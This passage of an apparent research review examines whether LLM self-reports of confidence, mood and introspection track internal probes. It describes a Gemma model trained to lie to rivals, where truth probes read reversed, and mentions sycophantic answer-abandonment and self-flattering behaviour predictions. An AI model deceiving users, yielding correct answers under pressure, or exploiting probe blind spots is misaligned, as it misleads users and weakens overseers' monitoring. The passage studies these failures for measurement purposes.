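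With rivals, the two are always opposite. If the probe follows the answer the game calls for, it will rank the true values backwards. The same scores then give two AUROCs that add up to one:

AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A score that far below chance means the probe's ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the signal was not lost. Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

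The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The secret value was also written in the prompt, so these probes may only have read a copy of it. The result shows that training did not destroy the signal, since the truth was still readable, but it does not show that the model used it.

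Refitting a probe can cause the same confusion. Jayabahu gave an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and refitted a probe for each wording on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 wordings. For one wording, both probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

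Frozen probes also failed when the model had to work out the secret value by comparing two quantities. They scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe and including cases where the competing explanations predict different results.

A probe for confidence could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a researcher trains it only on questions where the model stated high confidence in every right answer and low confidence in every wrong one. Nothing in those examples distinguishes "this answer is right" from "the model will state high confidence". If later training makes the model overconfident, the probe's reading may rise with the stated confidence, keeping the gap small even though both are too high. Adding wrong answers stated with high confidence and right answers stated with low confidence to the training examples would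 let the probe learn the difference.

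## Have training and steering made reports better?

Researchers have tried to improve models' reports by retraining the models or altering their activations. Five recent experiments can be compared on whether the reports improved when judged against the right answers, whether researchers remeasured the probe afterwards, whether accuracy changed, whether there was a control, and whether the gain carried over to new data.

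### Training on the model's own success rate

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of its ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan included a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, which kept wrong answers out of the training data.

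It also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its verbal confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. This result met the registered plan's criterion for stopping.

Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. This result is exploratory, because the change came after the failure and the run used one model and one random seed. The improvement was large whether measured by the paper's paired comparison (0.168, 95% interval 0.132 to 0.203) or by the difference between the two AUROCs (0.220).

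The new reports have essentially two values. The model stated 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. These reports are useful for finding likely mistakes, but each value is 17 to 18 points too extreme.

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501. Both copies fitted their training data about equally well, so the control had memorised its shuffled targets. Only training on the real targets carried over to new questions. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come just from practice with the format.

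Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the training data probably didn't cause this, since accuracy fell just as far in the run that excluded them. The model's answers changed along with its reports, so the AUROC may have risen partly because the new answers were easier to judge. The control's accuracy would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it for these questions. There was also no reliable improvement among questions of similar difficulty, so the model may mainly have learned which questions are hard for it.

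The evidence from new data is weak. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions does not easily explain a 23-point gain in accuracy. Cacioli also needed a different script to parse each model's replies, and could parse only 66 of the control's 498, which makes the control a poor comparison here.

Before training, Cacioli's main probe had an AUROC of 0.805. The paper does not report a probe for the trained model. The trained model's report has an AUROC only 0.03 below the old probe's, but the two scores come from different sets of answers, which contain different mistakes.

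The paper also claims that the trained report recovers about 77.5% of the discrimination in the ten-sample signal, which restates the 22.5% loss mentioned earlier. Measured from chance, the share recovered is (0.774 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5), or about 55%. The untrained model's report already recovered 11%, so training added about 44 percentage points. The ten-sample signal is also an unrealistic target, because counting how many of the ten answers were right requires the answer key.

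### Training on the probe's scores

Xi and colleagues used their probe to write the training targets:

1. Qwen3-14B answered each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, writing out its reasoning and a confidence each time.
2. The probe scored every answer.
3. A script replaced the final confidence with the probe's score and changed any confidence stated in the reasoning to match. In the York trace, 85 became 66 in both places, and the answer remained York.
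4. Another model checked that the wording fitted the new number, since a trace might call an answer "definitely true" and then give it a confidence of 35. For each question, Xi and colleagues kept one trace that passed, if there was one.
5. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these traces.

The trained model then states a confidence without any help from the probe. These are averages over three sets of factual questions that Xi and colleagues did not use for training:

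| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, with a conversion fitted on TriviaQA | same answers | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Copy trained on the original stated confidence (control) | 28.1% | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Copy trained on the share of right answers | 27.8% | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Copy trained on the probe's scores | 27.9% | 0.113 | 0.783 |
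| Model trained directly on outcomes (ConfTuner) | 25.8% | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe on the original model | same answers | 0.062 | 0.795 |

The most striking result is the fall in ECE from 0.542 to 0.113, but converting the old model's numbers is enough to achieve more than 60% of it. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because no such conversion could have produced it. The control's AUROC barely moved, so the new targets caused the rise. Accuracy rose by about two points in both copies, which suggests that this gain came from starting with the base model rather than from the probe.

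The improvement was uneven. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, about 7% of which the models answer correctly, AUROC rose only from 0.627 to 0.671, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 on each figure. But the better ranking carried over to competition mathematics, where the copy trained on the probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the control.

Surprisingly, the probe's scores made better targets than the share of right answers, even though they estimate the model's true success rate less accurately. With ten samples per question, the typical error is 0.19 for the average probe score and 0.08 for the share of right answers. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to predict the probe's scores because they come from its own hidden states, but can only memorise the rest of the variation in success rates question by question. Their experiments on Qwen3-14B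 fit this explanation but don't prove it.

ConfTuner, which uses no probe, had the best AUROC, although this was from a single run. But it trains only the final number. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence level within the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. In one typical case, the confidence was around 60% in the reasoning but 20 in the final score. In the copy trained on the probe's scores, such conflicts occurred in only 0.1% of the responses that gave both numbers.

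Xi and colleagues applied their probe only to the original model's answers, where it reached an AUROC of 0.795. The trained model's reports come close, at 0.783, but they do not report how a probe would perform on the trained model.

### Why agreement with the probe can't be the test

When the probe supplies the training targets, training directly narrows the gap between the model's reports and the probe. A small gap then shows only that the model learned its targets, and a report that copies the probe also copies its errors.

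Xi and colleagues' models did learn to reproduce the confidence scores they were trained on. On TriviaQA, the confidence of the copy trained on the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those scores and 0.77 with the original stated confidence. The control's confidence had a correlation of 0.77 with the probe's scores and 0.82 with the original stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the probe had an AUROC of only about 0.7, but the confidence of the copy trained on its scores still had a correlation of 0.76 with them.

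The trained copy also picked up the probe's mistakes. On 86 TriviaQA questions, the probe's score was moderately lower than the share of sampled answers that agreed. The probe understated the original model's accuracy on these questions by 12 points, and the trained copy understated its own accuracy by 9 points.

Confident misconceptions are a more serious shared error. Xi and colleagues repeated their method on MMLU and asked each test question four times, with the options in a different order each time. They then grouped the questions by whether the model's usual answer stayed the same:

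| Model's usual answer | Accuracy | Original report | Probe | Trained report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | 98–99% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Changed with the order | 42–45% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Same wrong answer in every order | 4–6% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the gap between report and probe fell by roughly 90%, from about 0.22 to 0.02. The report became less overconfident, but it and the probe were both still more than 60 points too high, so someone who looked only at the gap would wrongly think the problem was almost solved.

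Judging the reports against the right answers avoids this mistake. On all the MMLU test questions, the trained report's AUROC was 0.854, up from 0.729 for the original, and its ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023. On MMLU-Pro, which the model had not trained on, the report ranked answers slightly better than the original model's probe, with an AUROC of 0.843 compared with 0.828. The training did improve the reports, but the evidence for that comes from the answer key. A second probe would be a poor substitute because it could miss the same misconceptions as the first.

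### Steering the stated confidence

Miao and Ungar changed the model's activations rather than its weights while it stated its confidence. They had found that the activation directions for accuracy and stated confidence are almost unrelated. After they removed ten directions that predict stated confidence, a probe for accuracy still explained 72–96% as much variance as before. This suggested that they could change the stated number without disturbing the model's internal information about its chances of being right.

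To find a direction that controls confidence, they asked each question with 11 different prompts, some of which urged caution. They then subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated less than 25% from the average when it stated more than 75%. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector v to a hidden state h raises or lowers the stated confidence:

h′ = h + αv

On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence went from 18% at α = −0.75 to 86% at α = 0.75.

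The full method chooses a different α for each question. A probe predicts how often the model will answer the question correctly, and a curve fitted on other questions gives the α that should make the model report a matching confidence. Miao and Ungar then asked the model for its confidence 50 times with this α and averaged the replies. On MATH, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

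The model answered the questions in a separate run without steering, so steering could not change its accuracy and the original probe still applied. This is an advantage over retraining. The separate run mattered because steering confidence lowered accuracy when the model gave its answer and its confidence together.

But steering confidence on every question towards the model's average success rate could also bring ECE close to zero. Miao and Ungar report neither AUROC nor a control with constant or shuffled targets. Their probe did predict success rates on unseen questions, so the steered reports probably reflect some of that information. The vector from MATH also moved confidence up and down on three other question sets, but they tested the full method's calibration only on MATH.

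Steering also has limited practical value for improving reports, because it requires the activations and a trained probe, and anyone with both can read the probe's score directly. The experiment is better evidence that researchers can control the confidence a model states than that the model has become better at reporting on itself.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning, without using a probe to set the targets. The reward depended on the stated confidence p:

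reward = 2p − p² for a right answer

reward = −p² for a wrong answer

If the model states confidence p and has a chance q of being right, its average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. The average reward is then q², so the model also earns more by answering correctly. Wang, Luo and colleagues used this same reward on Qwen3-8B, where ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

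Guo and colleagues report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The 0.383 figure doesn't fit their other results. Before training, stated confidence averaged 86.9%, 52 points above accuracy, and ECE can't be smaller than that difference. If the averages are right, the starting ECE was at least 0.52 and the improvement was larger than they report.

The paper doesn't give an AUROC for stated confidence, but other figures suggest that it became more informative. The Brier score after training was 0.166. A model that always stated 35.8% would have scored 0.230, so the reports must contain some information about which answers are right. The correlation between stated confidence and how often the model answered a question correctly rose from 0.18 to 0.52. As with any comparison across questions, much of this may come from the model recognising hard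 ones.

The results also varied between question sets. On TriviaQA, ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211, because the model went from overconfident to underconfident. The published averages imply that it ended up stating about 48% confidence on average while getting 68% right. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, it stated about 44% and got 28% right. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when researchers pool question sets, which may be why the overall ECE of 0.049 is lower than the ECE on four of the five sets.

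Guo and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, such as rescaling the confidences, and the simpler methods left a higher ECE. They don't describe a control trained with scrambled rewards or with a reward for accuracy alone, and they don't report a correctness probe before and after this training. They did compare hidden states at the point where the model writes its confidence, and found that the overall geometry hardly changed. That makes a large drift at that point less likely, but it doesn't show how well a probe could predict correctness.

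This kind of reward doesn't always work. When Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout their longest run, but they had done little tuning.

### Selecting for accurate self-reports

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original weights towards the changes that scored best. Each copy answered a question and, in a separate conversation, replied Yes or No when asked whether it knew the answer. It got one point for a right answer and one point if the Yes or No matched whether its answer was right. A copy could not gain by answering wrongly on purpose and then replying No, because that earned one point, while a right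 answer with a Yes earned two.

The paper measures the reports with d′, counting a Yes for a right answer as a hit and a Yes for a wrong answer as a false alarm. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ on TriviaQA rose from 0.20 to 0.93 after training. The paper's other figures imply that, before training, the model said Yes for 58% of the questions it answered correctly and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the shares were 58% and 23%. Accuracy hardly changed, from 42.9% to 41.9%, so this is a fairly clear case of better reports.

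The other four models also improved, reaching a d′ between 0.89 and 1.02. Accuracy also changed in some of them, with the largest change in Qwen2.5 3B, where it rose from 35.7% to 51.2%. Besides scoring the Yes or No replies, Park and colleagues used each model's probability of saying Yes as its confidence, and the AUROC of all three Qwen models rose to about 0.75.

They also tested a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. They measured how often the answer's correctness, the Yes or No reply and the response to this new prompt all agreed. For Qwen2.5 3B, this share rose from 28.9% to 59.7%. It also rose for the other two Qwen models, but stayed below what either would have scored by always claiming to know or always claiming not to know. The evidence that the skill carries over to a new format is good for one model and weaker for the other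 two.

Another test used invented facts, which could not have appeared in the model's original training data. Park and colleagues taught these facts to Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained its self-reports on TriviaQA, and then asked about the invented facts. The d′ was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without self-report training.

A d′ of 0.65 would be strong evidence, but the other results cast doubt on it. The model got 51.09% of the questions right, so always saying No would have matched the outcome 48.91% of the time, and its actual replies matched 48.97%. If these figures describe the same replies, d′ can be above zero only if the model said Yes to no more than about 3% of the questions. The 0.65 would then depend on very few replies.

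The paper's main text reports neither a probe nor a control trained with scrambled rewards.

### Which reports got better?

| Intervention | Report judged by right answers | Probe after the change | Accuracy | Control for the targets or rewards | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on success rates, registered run | AUROC 0.554 to 0.509 | Not reported | −7.6 points | Shuffled targets | No gain to carry over |
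| Training on success rates, exploratory run | AUROC 0.554 to 0.774 | Not reported | −7.5 points | Shuffled targets | Weak evidence from MMLU |
| Training on probe scores | AUROC 0.715 to 0.783 | Not reported | +2.1 points | Original confidence as target | Other factual questions and mathematics |
| Steering by the probe | ECE fell, AUROC not reported | Original probe still applies | Unchanged | None reported | Calibration tested on MATH only |
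| Rewarding confidence | ECE and Brier score fell, AUROC not reported | Not reported | +1.3 points | None with altered rewards | Uneven across five question sets |
| Evolutionary fine-tuning (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | d′ 0.20 to 0.93 | None in the main text | −1.0 point | None in the main text | Mixed for a new prompt, doubtful for invented facts |

The evidence of better reports is strongest for training on the probe's scores. Xi and colleagues found that both ranking and calibration improved on new questions, while a control that differed only in its targets did not improve. The evidence is next strongest for the evolutionary method, mainly because of the model whose accuracy barely changed. The exploratory run on success rates has an excellent control, but it needs replication, and users would have to accept less accurate answers. The reward-trained model's reports probably improved too, but without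 an AUROC it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The published steering results establish better calibration on one set of problems.

None of these conclusions depends on the gap between report and probe. The main results don't include a new probe reading for the retrained models, so we can't tell from them whether the gap narrowed.

Better reports also don't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.948 across all answers to TriviaQA, but only 0.743 when ranking right and wrong answers to the same question. Across their four factual question sets, the same-question AUROC was 0.650, about the same as counting how often each answer came up. A model that learns to state such a probe's scores will mostly get better at flagging hard questions.

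## What if there is no right answer to check against?

Researchers can check a model's confidence against an answer key, but they have no such key when a model rates its own wellbeing at 7 out of 9. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collects such ratings in its welfare assessments. To check either the rating or a probe for the same state, researchers can only compare the two and run some indirect tests.

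Without a right answer to check against, agreement between a model's report and a probe is hard to interpret. If they converge, both may have started to follow something else, such as the mood of the conversation. The model's rating is a digit and the probe's score is a position along a direction in the activations, so they have no common unit, and a "gap" between them usually means a weak correlation. Modelling the two as separate outcomes still shows which one moved, but it can't establish which was right.

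### Ratings and probes in the same conversations

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared ratings with probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, on topics such as a cheap house move or a rejected job application.

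To build each probe, Martorell and Bianchi had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, under opposite instructions such as to be sad and to be happy. The probe's direction comes from the difference between the average activations in the two cases. They then steered the models both ways along each probe's direction and asked another model which of two responses sounded, for example, happier or more interested. It picked the intended response 63–97% of the time, depending on the model and state. So the probes do pick up how a model expresses a mood, though Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may not detect any state beyond that expression.

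After every response, the researchers copied the conversation so that their questions could not affect later turns. In the copy, they asked the model to rate how happy (or interested, focused or impulsive) it was "right now" from 0 to 9. They recorded the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which reduces the clumping seen when models simply write a number.

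Over ten turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe's score fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings and probe scores for interest and focus diverged in the same way. Both rose only for impulsivity. If the ratings and probes measured the same thing, they should not drift in opposite directions.

The ratings and probe scores could still match on which conversations were happier at a given turn. Martorell and Bianchi therefore removed the drift and measured how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of change in the probe's score. They read the probe in three places: averaged over the response before the rating question, at the start of the model's answer, and at the start of the next response where nobody had asked for a rating.

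| State | Before the question | After the question | Next ordinary response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings. After the question, it was positive and significant in 19, and in those the probe explained 13.6%. Picking only significant results inflates both percentages, which are 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 combinations.

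### How the question changes the reading

In both the second and third columns of the table, the probe reads the first token of a model's message. The columns differ only in whether the user's last message asked for a rating or continued the conversation. Compared with the ordinary message, the rating question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last response, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted it by the same amount.

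A uniform shift in probe scores wouldn't affect the association, but the rating question also changed the conversations' scores relative to one another. Probe scores at the start of consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50 when no rating question came between them. The median correlation was 0.12 between the score after the rating question and the score at the next ordinary response.

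Changing when the probe is read can therefore narrow the gap on its own. Suppose a team reads the probe before the question in its first study and after it in its second. With the same models, conversations and ratings, the variance explained would rise from 1.0% to 8.4%, and the team could report that the models' ratings had come closer to their internal states. Martorell and Bianchi note that the few earlier comparisons of this kind, including one by Anthropic, used only probe readings taken after the question.

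The question is how the model feels "right now", which is one reason to prefer the later reading, but this wording explains little of the difference. When Martorell and Bianchi asked instead how the model had felt while writing its last response, the association with the earlier reading rose by only 0.03 to 0.05 for three of the states, and did not reliably rise for wellbeing. The later reading also comes from the same step of computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to write, in which case the probe has moved towards the report.

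Stated confidence may suffer less from this, since Kumaran and colleagues found a trace of it before the point where the model writes a number. For the four moods, however, the association with the earlier reading was no stronger in larger models. Martorell and Bianchi tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters and used only one wording per state, so bigger models or other formats might do better.

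### Why steering isn't enough

Correlations can't show whether a model uses its internal state to produce the rating. Martorell and Bianchi tested this by steering each model along the probe for the state it was rating. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Switching from steering towards "sad" to steering equally hard towards "happy" raised the happiness rating by 2.1 points on average, and the equivalent switches raised the other ratings by about one point.

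This is good evidence that the rating depends on something the push changed, but it doesn't show that the rating is specific to the state the probe is named after. A push towards happiness might make the model more positive about everything, which would raise its ratings of interest and focus too. A large enough push in any direction might also disturb the rating.

In LLaMA 1B, steering along the interest probe moved the interest rating by 0.70 points, while one of 20 random directions of the same size moved it by 3.83. Across the two models Martorell and Bianchi tested this way, the probe had a larger effect than every random direction in only four of eight cases.

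The correlations also suggest that the ratings are not very specific. After the question, a rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, about the 8 expected by chance. LLaMA 8B's happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A finer test somewhat favoured the matching probes over shuffled ones, so the ratings are at least slightly specific. But a model's rating of its own mood was associated almost as strongly with its rating of the user's mood (0.27 to 0.38) as with its rating of how "the assistant" seemed (0.31 to 0.44).

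Martorell and Bianchi also varied when they steered LLaMA 3B. Steering only the last response moved the probe's score for that response by at least nine times its usual standard deviation, but barely changed the rating. Steering from the question onwards reproduced 68–104% of the full effect. In this model, at least, the rating depends mostly on what happens while the model processes the question, and hardly at all on the state the question asks about.

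### Planting a known state

Researchers can get a known answer to check against by creating the internal state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern of a known concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. One such pattern came from subtracting the activations for a control text from those for a text in capital letters. With this pattern injected, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting, before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

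Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. If we treat these reports as a yes-or-no signal with 20% sensitivity and perfect specificity, the AUROC is about 0.60. A "no" from such a model is therefore very weak evidence that nothing was injected, although a "yes" is informative.

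Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own output. The report must also rest on an internal representation of the state, so that the model has registered something like "a thought about love" and isn't just being pushed to write "love". The injection experiments address the first three conditions, but Lindsey considers the evidence for the fourth indirect. Lindsey also notes that the models usually fail, that they may invent further details about their experience, and that injection puts them in an unnatural situation.

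In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered part of the computation in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The alterations included switching off or rescaling activations in one layer. For comparison, Ferrara asked the same question in sham runs with no alteration. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from the two models with the most data, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

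Linear probes could detect the alteration in the activations of those same two models, identifying altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report similar changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, on directions it had not seen in training. So the test could have detected accurate reports if the models had given them.

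Here the gap between report and probe has a clear meaning, because both can be scored against what Ferrara did. But the gap doesn't show that the untrained models had an unused ability, since only the probes and the successful copy had learned from labelled examples. The yes-or-no format also hid some information. Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed in every run that could be scored, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. That confidence distinguished altered runs from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

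The drop in confidence may be a reaction to disruption in general. Ferrara tested for this in the yes-or-no reports by adding random disturbances, but their effect on the output closely matched that of the intended alteration only in Qwen2.5-7B. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after a random disturbance than after the intended alteration.

Ferrara's null result and Lindsey's positive one are compatible. The two studies used different models, and switching off an activation, unlike injecting a concept, doesn't give a model anything to name.

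### Noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest a simpler explanation for injection results like Lindsey's: the model may notice only that something is unusual. They added a condition that left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. If the model can tell when its activations have been altered, it should not report an injection in this condition.

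Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often labelled the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

This is a strong objection to reading "I detect an injected thought" literally. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model is reporting something internal, because a model could register an odd state without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues make this point themselves. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are not public. General oddness also doesn't explain how a model names the right concept, although an injected pattern might simply push it towards related words.

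They also raise a broader objection to causal evidence. Every output of a language model depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its representation of sentiment, and changing that representation would change the label, but nobody would call this introspection. The same argument applies when steering changes a model's happiness rating.

### Could an outsider give the same report?

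A report may also match an internal measurement because both depend on the same text. A conversation about a rejected job application could lower both a model's rating of its own happiness and the wellbeing probe's score, and someone who had only read the transcript might give the same rating. Probes that detect question difficulty raise the same worry. Researchers can test for this by asking an outsider to rate the model's happiness from the text alone.

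Singh and colleagues applied this test to work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had studied conflicts between a fact a model has stored (the capital of France is Paris) and a false claim in the prompt (it is Rome). They measured how strongly each belief showed up in the model's layers, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had done any processing:

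| Model and belief | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, stored fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, stored fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier succeeded without any indication that the prompt contained a false claim, though it may have benefited from more examples, since its training set came from half of the 900 available. Its success shows that the task can be done without access to internal states, which undercuts the original evidence even though it doesn't show that the models did it that way.

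They also revisited the experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues had models label sentences according to the models' own activations. When the labels came from a probe trained on randomly shuffled categories, and so no longer followed the sentences' meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This fits the idea that the model had been relying on meaning. But an arbitrary direction may simply be harder to learn, so the failure doesn't prove that the model had no access to its activations in the original task.

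Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about something they could check: their own behaviour. The study covers nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation has many conditions, such as different school subjects, and the models had to predict their rate of the behaviour in each. The controls asked the same questions about AI agents in general, or used other models' answers:

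| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the test questions | 0.35 |
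| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The controls show that a model does just as well when the question isn't about itself, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.24 isn't by itself evidence that better prompting brought out self-knowledge. The 0.35 exaggerates the point a little, because averaging several models' answers removes noise. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

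When models worked from a description of a behaviour where a high rate is harmful, they did give clearly lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15. Their predictions may still contain a little model-specific information, since those made from the test questions added slightly to what other models' behaviour could predict (partial correlation 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20).

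### When training makes a model more typical

If a model asked about itself describes AI assistants in general, its self-descriptions can become more accurate just because its behaviour becomes more typical. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this after fine-tuning four models on records of each model's own behaviour. They measured how much fine-tuning improved the accuracy with which each model's self-report predicted its behaviour on a test of demographic bias, then subtracted the improvement in predictions made from other models' behaviour. Those predictions use nothing from the model itself, so they can improve only if its behaviour has become more typical.

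| Model | Change in self-report's correlation | Change in prediction from other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

The control removed more than half of Llama's gain, and essentially all of the gain for another copy of Llama that had learned to predict features of its next response. Gemma kept most of its gain, which is the best sign here that training taught a model something about itself. The remaining gains were narrow, with no consistent improvement on tests of capability or of whether the model gives in to objections.

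DeepSeek has the second-largest difference in the last column, 0.135, but its self-report hardly improved. Most of the difference comes from the baseline getting worse as the model became less typical.

### Reports that improve without training on reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) make the strongest case for the favourable reading in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had hidden weights for five features, such as noise and price. The weights were random, so the model could not infer them from common sense about washing machines, and the training data showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, the model had to state the weights.

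After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The stated weights had moved much closer to the behaviour while the behaviour stayed close to the planted target, and nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Increasing typicality can't explain this, because the model was learning arbitrary preferences.

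Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require checking the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on one new character, with one add-on attached to the 1,000-step model and the other to the 3,000-step model. They then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones (a difference of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36). This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same machinery as the choices they describe.

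However, every accurate reporter was built on the later model and every inaccurate one on the earlier, so the measure may partly reflect how long the underlying model was trained. The result also depended on scale, since among the Qwen3 models trained in the ordinary way, only the 32-billion-parameter one began to report its new preferences accurately.

A stable preference is also easier to report than a passing state. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers who introduced this design acknowledged that a model might draw on stored knowledge about itself instead of monitoring its processing as it happens. Stored knowledge would be enough to report how Gregor Samsa weighs noise against price, but not how interested the model is in a conversation right now.

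## What must a study report for a narrowing gap to mean something?

A study has to report enough for readers to rule out the ways a gap can narrow without progress. Researchers have to plan much of this before they change the model, because they can't always go back and take a measurement they missed.

### Before changing the model

1. Choose the questions, and keep a fresh set out of all training, probe fitting and layer selection, because scores on familiar questions can improve while scores on others get worse.
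2. Fix the prompt, the confidence format and the script that reads the replies, because changing any of these can change the scores of an unchanged model.
3. Name the main metric, because the gap can narrow in ECE but not in AUROC.
4. Fix the layer and the token where the probe reads, because some positions give much higher scores than others.
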